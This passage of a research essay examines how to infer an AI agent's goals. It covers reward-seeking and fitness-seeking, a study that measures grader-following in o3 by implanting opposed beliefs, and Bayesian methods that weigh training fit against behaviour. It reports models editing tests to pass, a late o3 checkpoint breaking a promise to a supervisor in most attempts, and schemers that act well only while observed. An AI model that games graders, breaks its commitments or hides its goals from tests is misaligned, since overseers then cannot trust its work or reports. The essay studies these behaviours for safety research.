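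The same reasoning supports several goals close to reward, so the argument is about fitness-seekers in general. An agent might care only about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted reward that follows it, because a basic policy gradient method uses that return to strengthen the action. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, so this agent behaves like one that wants reward for the whole episode. Another agent might want to be the model that the company deploys, and would give up reward if a high score made deployment less likely. Redwood Research regards these goals as about as plausible as wanting reward, so even a correct prediction of fitness-seeking would leave much of the agent's later behaviour uncertain.

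Redwood Research also says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. Inoculation prompting, for instance, can bring well-meaning motivations close to the maximum fit. Nobody knows how close a model's final motivations will come to that maximum. Fit matters most when selection is strong and nothing prevents the model from trying out the relevant motivations. Real motivations will probably be mixed, and a model that mostly wants reward but has some goodwill might behave better once it believes training is over.

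Reward-seeking is more likely to be simple for a language model than for a maze agent, because a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about tests, grades and rewards.

### Gaming the task or wanting the reward

Language models exploit flawed tests, and many people took this as evidence that they want reward. Alex Turner, who had argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't by default produce agents that want reward, replied in 2025 that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the task as specified, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number. Turner thinks almost all the cases researchers have seen are specification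 gaming.

Turner points to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. This is good evidence that the model had no strong inclination to tamper. The result is less informative about models that never tamper but choose their ordinary actions by considering what will score well, and Turner acknowledges that no experimental data existed on such models. Redwood Research counts them as reward-seekers, so part of the disagreement is over what "reward-seeker" means.

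Turner has also moved partway towards the opposing view. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent wouldn't have a concept of reward early in training, so training couldn't make reward its main goal. He no longer accepts this for language models, because they learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning starts. They are also trained on text that describes clever AI systems as chasing reward, and may come to act that way. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a model that had to choose between getting more reward and completing the task would have to choose reward in over 70% of cases, across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

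A model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish whether it is a reward-seeker. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do this" may only mean "to do well". It may also be imitating how AI systems talk in its training text, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. A better test is to change what the model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The table gives the expected results for a model that learns that users prefer single quotation marks in code but that its grader, the process that scores its output, rewards double ones. The last column concerns Turner's test.

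| What the model has | Which quotation marks it uses | What it does if it can get reward without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to serve users | Single | The task |
| Fixed habits of gaming tests | Its usual ones | Whatever the habits produce |
| A wish to meet the grading criteria for code | Double | The task |
| A desire for reward | Double | Takes the reward |
| A long-term goal that reward serves | Double | Whatever best serves the long-term goal |

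### Changing beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these tests in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition includes schemers that obey the grader for the sake of some later goal, and it also counts an evaluation or a monitor outside training as a grader.

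The researchers changed the models' beliefs with synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote thousands of invented papers, news articles, memos and textbooks about a world in which some claim is true. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict this text. They preferred this to stating the claim in a prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model under study could have imitated that behaviour.

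A belief about the grader alone would prove little. A model that learns that graders reward double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please users. In early trials the researchers saw models make this kind of inference. They therefore taught each model two opposed beliefs at once, for example that the grader rewards double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. Each side of the conflict had about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens (pieces of text). In the companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the measure is:

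grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the paper first converts each rate to log-odds so that changes can still show up in features that are already very common or very rare.

The researchers used three Python style features: quotation marks, two ways of building a list, and two ways of handling errors. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European Union law, which served as a control. Pairing them gives six conflicts. Each conflict used all three features in both directions, which made 36 finetuned copies of every model stage.

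### More training, more weight on the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the earliest stage to the latest against all three rivals. Given the sampling error in the models' responses, the probability of a real increase rounded to 1.000 in each case.

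The gaps changed much less in the conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The corresponding probabilities were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980, so one of these gaps probably rose too. If later models were simply better at absorbing documents about any authority, all six gaps should have grown by similar amounts.

The rise was clear on short programming questions and on a coding task in which the model has to make a promise. It was less certain on a set of practice exercises that the model solved over several steps, where the probability of a rise was between 0.60 and 0.81. On coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably fell (the probability of a rise was 0.17). The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that these tasks may bring out less reward-seeking or that the models may recall the documents less often there.

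A second experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke the promise.

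| Stage of training | Belief: grader rewards finishing | Belief: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late model broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing as it did before reading any documents. So the large effect came from the opposite belief, which made the model much more honest. The early model became more honest under both beliefs, probably because all the documents draw attention to honesty. In another test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, the gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early model and large for the late one.

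### Does the method measure what it claims to?

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models whose preferences they had chosen. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

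A stronger check used two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. When the models chose between ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had separately judged that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so a habit of editing test files can't by itself explain why these models followed the grader's preference about lists.

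The researchers also looked for other explanations of the rise in o3. When asked directly, models from all four stages could identify what the grader preferred. The rise persisted when the researchers compared responses with similar amounts of reasoning, and when they used plain rates instead of log-odds. Later models did mention the documents more often, with mentions rising from about 1% to 11% of the longest responses on ten of the tasks. The rise in o3 remained when the researchers compared only responses that recalled the documents correctly, but on those ten tasks this kept at most 1.1% of the early model's responses.

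That restriction can't fully separate willingness to obey the grader from attention to it. On the four tasks where the researchers counted mentions by party, the models wrote almost exclusively about the grader's preferences, so the restriction probably selects responses in which the model was already thinking about the grader. Training may have made the models think about the grader more often, and some of the rise would then reflect that change rather than a greater readiness to obey the grader when they think about it.

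When the preferences were stated in the prompt instead, both the early and late models favored the grader, but this preference didn't grow consistently. When the conflict between grader and users appeared in the user's message, the gap rose from 56 points in the early model to 69 in the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the conflict appeared in other parts of the prompt, the early model had the larger gaps. In five further tests with stated preferences, the early model scored higher on two, the late model scored higher on two, and they tied on one.

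Højmark and colleagues explain this mainly by the late model's tendency to reason about whether it is in a test. The late model was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its response to anything in a prompt. Both explanations are reasonable. But the researchers also count the prompt method's failure to show the rise they expected as evidence against that method, and they refined their documents and training recipe extensively before they got reliable results. If someone chooses a method partly because it gives the expected answer, that answer is weaker evidence. The models from Redwood Research help with this problem because other people had trained them and there was independent reason to expect a larger gap.

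Each figure comes from one finetuned copy per condition. When one condition was repeated with five overlapping samples of documents and an earlier recipe, the rates varied by only 4 to 6 points. The larger limitation is that all the evidence on the trend in o3 comes from a single training run, tested mostly on short tasks. The method may also stop working over time. In a discussion of the version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust fake documents. The researchers replied that they somewhat expect such documents to fail with more capable models. They scanned about 80,000 responses and found only one in which a model raised the possibility that the implanted information was false, though a model could doubt the information without writing that down.

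### Does fit explain the rise?

The rule correctly predicts the direction of the change, but it explains the change only if following the grader earned the o3 models more reward than serving users would have. The study doesn't report how often the tests in that run were wrong, or how much reward the models gained by attending to the grader. If the tests were nearly perfect, the two goals would have earned almost the same reward, and the rise would have to come from something else, such as thinking about scores being useful across many tasks. The cheating models don't settle this, because they were compared with models that hadn't had the extra training. An otherwise identical run with corrected tests would show how much of the rise depends on the flaws.

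Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5 bears more directly on that premise. Højmark and colleagues report that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward. This suggests that attention to the grader earned the model some reward. However, Anthropic's own report, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, describes the effects of the suppression as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no serious increase in bad behaviour when it suppressed the representation. A model can also be aware of a grader without wanting to please it.

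A patchwork of fixed habits doesn't explain the o3 results well, because fixed habits wouldn't make a model change its quotation marks to suit whichever preference the documents attributed to the grader. A patchwork explains the results much better if it includes the motive "meet the grading criteria when writing code". That motive would produce all the results on style, and its strength could vary between kinds of task, as the measured rise did. The honesty experiment suggests a broader motive, since the late model's promise-keeping also depended on the grader. But the documents described dilemmas much like those in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how far the motive extends beyond such dilemmas.

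Turner's prediction concerns a choice between reward and the task, and none of the main experiments offered a model that choice. The nearest case is one of the five further tests with stated preferences, in which a user asks for an odd or an even number while a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards the opposite. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked by hand, the late model was asked for a random odd number and answered 4. They report that the early and late models both acted like reward-seekers in a substantial share of attempts across the five tests. But a model could also give an answer like 4 because it mistook the block of text for the real instruction.

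If a model has just been through long reinforcement learning on code and has had no safety training, the evidence justifies a substantial prior probability that it has a motive to satisfy whatever grades its code. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that a single desire for reward governs everything the model does, even though both goals may fit the training equally well.

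## How should fit be combined with evidence from the agent's behaviour?

An observer who knows how an agent trained can also watch what it does. Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of information:

P(goal | training, behaviour) ∝ P(goal | training) × P(behaviour | goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Fit belongs in the first factor, the goal's prior weight, along with simplicity and anything else that affects what training produces. The second factor is the likelihood of the observed behaviour.

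Strictly, the second factor should be P(behaviour | goal, training). Leaving out the training assumes that once we know the goal, knowing the training wouldn't help us predict behaviour. That is false if the hypothesis is only "wants cheese", because a cheese-seeker trained in small mazes may get lost in large ones. The observer can fix this by using a fuller hypothesis, such as "wants cheese and finds its way through nine in ten mazes of this size". Each combination of goal, skill and beliefs then needs its own prior weight.

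### A worked example

These numbers are invented. Suppose "go to the corner" is the simpler goal for the mouse's network, and simplicity alone makes it 20 times as probable as "go to the cheese". In training, a corner-seeker would have earned a reward of 0.98 and a cheese-seeker 1.00. If each unit of reward shifts the log-odds by 100, the 0.02 difference multiplies the odds of the corner goal by e^−2, or about 0.135. The prior odds are then about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the corner goal.

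The observer watches the trained mouse in fifty mazes with the cheese in the corner, and the mouse goes to the corner every time. This is equally likely under both goals, so the odds for the corner goal stay at 2.7 to 1. In the next maze the cheese is somewhere else, and the mouse goes to it. Suppose a cheese-seeker would do this with probability 0.9, since it sometimes gets lost, and a corner-seeker with probability 0.1, since it might run into the cheese on its way. The observation is nine times as probable under the cheese goal, so the odds for the corner goal fall to 0.3 to 1, and the probability of the cheese goal rises to about 77%.

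In logarithms the three influences simply add up:

log-odds of the cheese goal = −ln 20 + 100 × 0.02 + ln 9 ≈ −3.0 + 2.0 + 2.2 = 1.2

The difference in fit is slightly weaker evidence than the agent's behaviour in one informative maze. The table shows how the result changes if reward is given more or less weight.

| Log-odds per unit of reward | Probability of the cheese goal before any test | After one success | After two | After three |
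|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fit ignored) | 5% | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| 10 | 6% | 35% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 27% | 77% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

After one success, whether the number is 10 or 100 determines which goal is more probable, but after three successes it makes little difference. Nobody has measured this number for real agents. A couple more tests would therefore help this observer more than a better theory of how strongly training selects for reward.

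The last two columns assume that luck is independent from one maze to the next. Suppose instead that one corner-seeker in ten has learned to collect any cheese it sees and the others never do, while nine cheese-seekers in ten always find the cheese and the tenth never does. An unbroken run of successes is then nine times as probable under the cheese goal as under the corner goal, so the answer stays at 77% however many mazes of the same kind the observer adds. The observer has to treat the cheese-collecting corner-seeker as a separate hypothesis and find a test on which it behaves differently from a cheese-seeker.

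The choice of test matters even with simple hypotheses. The corner-seeking mice that Elliott and colleagues trained took cheese on their way, so reaching cheese that lies up and to the left is no evidence of a cheese goal. With the cheese on a random cell, a corner-seeking mouse succeeds about 29% of the time, so a success favours the cheese goal by at most 3.4 to 1. With the cheese below the mouse or to its right, one success is nearly conclusive evidence for the cheese goal. The opposed beliefs in the experiments on o3 also served to distinguish between hypotheses.

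### Counting the same episodes twice

An observer can calculate a goal's fit from the training situations and the reward rule, without looking at the finished agent. An easy mistake is to infer fit from the finished agent's score and then also count the episodes that produced that score as behavioural evidence.

Suppose the finished mouse runs through another 100 training mazes, two of which have the cheese away from the corner, and it reaches the cheese in both. Counted once, these two successes multiply the odds in favour of the cheese goal by 9 × 9 = 81. The odds started at 2.7 to 1 for the corner goal, so its probability falls to about 3%. Now suppose the observer first reasons that the mouse scored 1.00, so the cheese goal must fit better, and raises that goal's prior weight by a factor of 81. If the observer then updates on the mouse's behaviour in the same two mazes, the corner goal's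 probability falls to about 0.04%, because the observer has counted the two successes twice.

A training log can contribute to both the fit and the likelihood, provided that each uses different information from it. The mix of mazes and the rule for giving reward go into the fit, while the agent's behaviour is counted once, in the likelihood. Most of the log is poor evidence of how the trained agent behaves, because earlier versions of the agent produced it. A mouse that wandered about at step 500 may behave differently by step 5,000. If the observer takes prior weights from the formula of Elliott and colleagues and estimates regret from the logged trajectories, the prior already reflects the rewards in that log, and using them again in the likelihood would count them twice.

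### What a reward curve can tell us

A reward curve shows how close training gets to the best possible score. This helps to estimate the optimization tolerance, which is the shortfall that training leaves uncorrected. If runs with a certain method usually end within 0.01 of the best score, the tolerance is probably no larger than 0.01, and a competent corner-seeker with a regret of 0.02 would be surprising. If the runs usually end 0.05 short, the tolerance may be as large as 0.05, and the corner goal could survive. But the tolerance may also be much smaller, because the agent's clumsiness could account for the whole shortfall.

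Curves from other runs of the same method are the cleanest source for this estimate because they contain nothing about the agent's own behaviour. The observer can also use the agent's final score, but shouldn't then count the individual episodes as well, because the score is already evidence from behaviour.

The average score also has to be measured precisely enough to distinguish the candidate goals. A corner-seeker that fails in 2% of mazes has an expected score of 0.98. Over 100 episodes, the standard error of its average is about 0.014, so 0.98 is hard to tell from 1.00. Over 10,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.0014, and the two scores are easy to tell apart.

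### Does the agent want something else, or is it just bad at the task?

Suppose a mouse averages 0.90 in training. This is no reason to favour the corner goal, even though its fit of 0.98 is closer to 0.90 than the cheese goal's fit of 1.00. A cheese-seeker that gets lost in 10% of mazes scores 0.90, and so does a corner-seeker that gets lost in about 8%. Where the mouse fails is more useful evidence. If its failures are spread over all kinds of maze, it probably lacks skill. If they are mostly in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and the mouse runs efficiently to the corner in those mazes, it probably has another goal.

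Failure at a hard task is weak evidence about an agent's goal. Suppose a maze is so difficult that a cheese-seeker succeeds 20% of the time and a corner-seeker 10%. A failure then favours the hypothesis that the agent seeks the corner by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1. In the easy maze of the worked example, the same failure would favour it by 9 to 1.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show how an agent's errors can suggest that it is drawn to something besides its assigned goal. They asked the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. Its moves got worse as the grids got larger and the walls denser, as one would expect from limited skill. The researchers then added a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts,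 so its success rate gave almost no sign that it was drawn to the key. But it picked up the key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it.

That 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of random mistakes would have gone the same way. A second test is more informative. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. A general preference for one direction probably doesn't explain this, because rotating or reflecting ordinary grids made no significant difference to the model's performance. The model may have had a weak second goal of collecting keys, or it may only have believed, mistakenly, that keys are usually worth having.

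### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were early in treating the answer as a probability distribution instead of a single function. Their likelihood for an action a in state s is:

P(a in s | R) ∝ exp(α × Q*(s, a, R))

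Here Q* is the total reward, measured by R, that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The number α represents how confident the observer is in the agent's ability to choose well. When α is 0, every action is equally likely under every goal, so the agent's behaviour provides no evidence about its goal.

Suppose going to the cheese in the test maze is worth 1 to a cheese-seeker and 0 to a corner-seeker, and these values are reversed for going to the corner. Seeing the mouse go to the cheese then multiplies the odds of the cheese goal over the corner goal by e^α. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to α = 2.2. If the observer thought the mouse less capable and used α = 1, the two goals would end up about equally likely. With α = 5, the cheese goal would have a probability of 98%.

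The fifty uninformative mazes can't favour either goal, but they do show how reliably the mouse gets where it is going, and so how much weight to give its behaviour in the next maze. This estimate of reliability may be too high if the mouse has practised the route to the corner far more than any other.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent isn't exploring and that its policy doesn't change over time, which lets them multiply likelihoods across actions. They suggest several priors over rewards, including a uniform one. Gaussian and Laplacian priors suit tasks where most states matter little, and a Beta prior suits tasks where a few states are very valuable. For adventure games they use a prior under which similar states tend to have related rewards, since whether a door is locked doesn't affect the value of picking up treasure. They also prove that if the observer knows the whole of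 an optimal policy, Ng and Russell's earlier method amounts to choosing the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior.

All of these priors describe what reward functions are like in general, and none uses the agent's training history. However, one of the agents in the experiments was a learner whose training was deliberately stopped before it reached the best policy. For such an agent, P(goal | training) could replace the general prior.

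Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent whose ability is completely unknown. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A mouse that goes to the cheese may love cheese and plan well, or it may hate cheese and always choose the option it likes least. Without a prior over planners, P(behaviour | goal) therefore has no definite value.

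Simplicity does not exclude the perverse mouse. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a short extra instruction, so the two descriptions are about equally complex. Other useless descriptions are among the simplest, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and its planner outputs its actual behaviour whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that a sensible account of a human, with real preferences and particular biases, is more complex than these. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about plausible rewards and reasoning that no amount of observation can supply.

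The problem is less serious for someone who only wants to predict an agent, because the cheese-lover and the perverse cheese-hater behave identically as long as each keeps the same goal and planner. But if more training made each mouse better at planning how to get what it wants, the cheese-lover would get better at finding cheese and the cheese-hater would get better at avoiding it.

Knowing the training doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself, because both mice would have earned the same reward. The definition of fit excludes the perverse mouse only through the word "competently", and competence is an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. It seems safe for an agent that navigates many kinds of maze well, but less safe for one that keeps making the same mistake, since a bias and an unusual goal can then explain the behaviour equally well.

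### Inferring the objectives of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained small models of up to 8 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts, one from the trained model and one from the original model. They modelled a text's reward as a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation, and defined the likelihood as the probability that this reward ranks the trained model's text above the original model's.

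The researchers' prior is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight, so no feature starts out more important than another. They left out all information about the training because they knew the true reward and wanted to see whether behaviour alone could reveal it. The inferred reward separated toxic from harmless text well, and training the original model on it reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real classifier did. On a second task, helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked only about 73% of pairs correctly.

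Bou and colleagues avoid double counting by dividing the pairs into five separate batches and using the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed with every batch, and this affected training. A model trained on the reward inferred from the first batch alone learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself and breaking off abruptly, but models trained on later versions of the reward didn't do this. Feeding in the same batch five times would also narrow the posterior, however, so narrowing isn't proof of sound inference.

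The method recovers what changed between two versions of a model, on prompts like those it trained on. It doesn't establish what the model would pursue in cases where toxicity and some close substitute differ. The researchers find that the uncertainty of the inferred reward rises with the unfamiliarity of the input (correlation 0.989). Part of this is built into the method, since a weighted sum with uncertain weights becomes more uncertain as the features become more extreme.

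Another approach borrows from psychology. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that formal models of how people infer one another's goals from actions and words could serve as a benchmark for inferred rewards. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, such models would supply the missing normative assumptions, but those assumptions are about people, and a language model may go wrong in other ways.

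Arghal and colleagues place no prior on rewards. They compare the model's moves with a goal they gave it, and train small networks, called probes, to read its internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence can help separate goals from beliefs. If a mouse runs to an empty corner and its internal map has the cheese there, it may well want cheese. However, probes show only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to choose its moves.

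### When to set fit aside and when to use it

Fit makes no difference when the candidate goals would have earned the same reward. It is also safe to ignore when there are many good tests. Ten independent successes like the one in the worked example multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, which outweighs a reward difference of 0.02 even if each unit of reward shifts the log-odds by 1,000. An auditor checking whether training worked has another reason to leave fit out, because an auditor who starts by assuming that training probably produced the goal it rewarded is partly repeating the developer's own argument. The auditor can instead report how much the behaviour favours each goal and let readers apply their own priors.

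A cut-off is more suitable when the observer has a fair idea of the tolerance but not of how much reward differences matter within it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model training this way. If similar runs end within 0.03 of the best score, the corner goal, with its regret of 0.02, passes the cut-off, and fit gives no reason to lower its probability. It then keeps its 20 to 1 advantage from simplicity, and after one success in a test maze the cheese goal has a probability of 31%. If the runs end within 0.005, the corner goal fails the cut-off. It should still keep a small probability, because no later behaviour could raise a prior of exactly zero.

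A graded weight makes sense when someone has measured, on similar agents, how often each goal emerges at different levels of regret. If the measurement leaves the exchange rate uncertain, the observer should average the prior probabilities first and update afterwards. Suppose exchange rates of 10 and 100 are equally likely. The cheese goal's prior is the average of 5.8% and 27%, which is 16%, and one success raises it to 64%. Averaging the two updated probabilities from the table would give 56%, which is too low because the success is also evidence that reward matters a lot.

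In each case, the observer should calculate fit from the reward the agent actually received in training, including any faults in it, and give fit less weight for goals the agent had little chance to act on.

These rules don't help much with a schemer, which may earn the same training reward as an agent with the intended goal and behave the same way in every test it recognizes. If a schemer reveals its goal in 1% of tests, 50 clean results favour the intended goal by only 1.7 to 1, and it takes about 300 to reach 20 to 1. These figures also assume that the schemer's slips are independent, but a careful agent might make none until it no longer believes anyone is watching.
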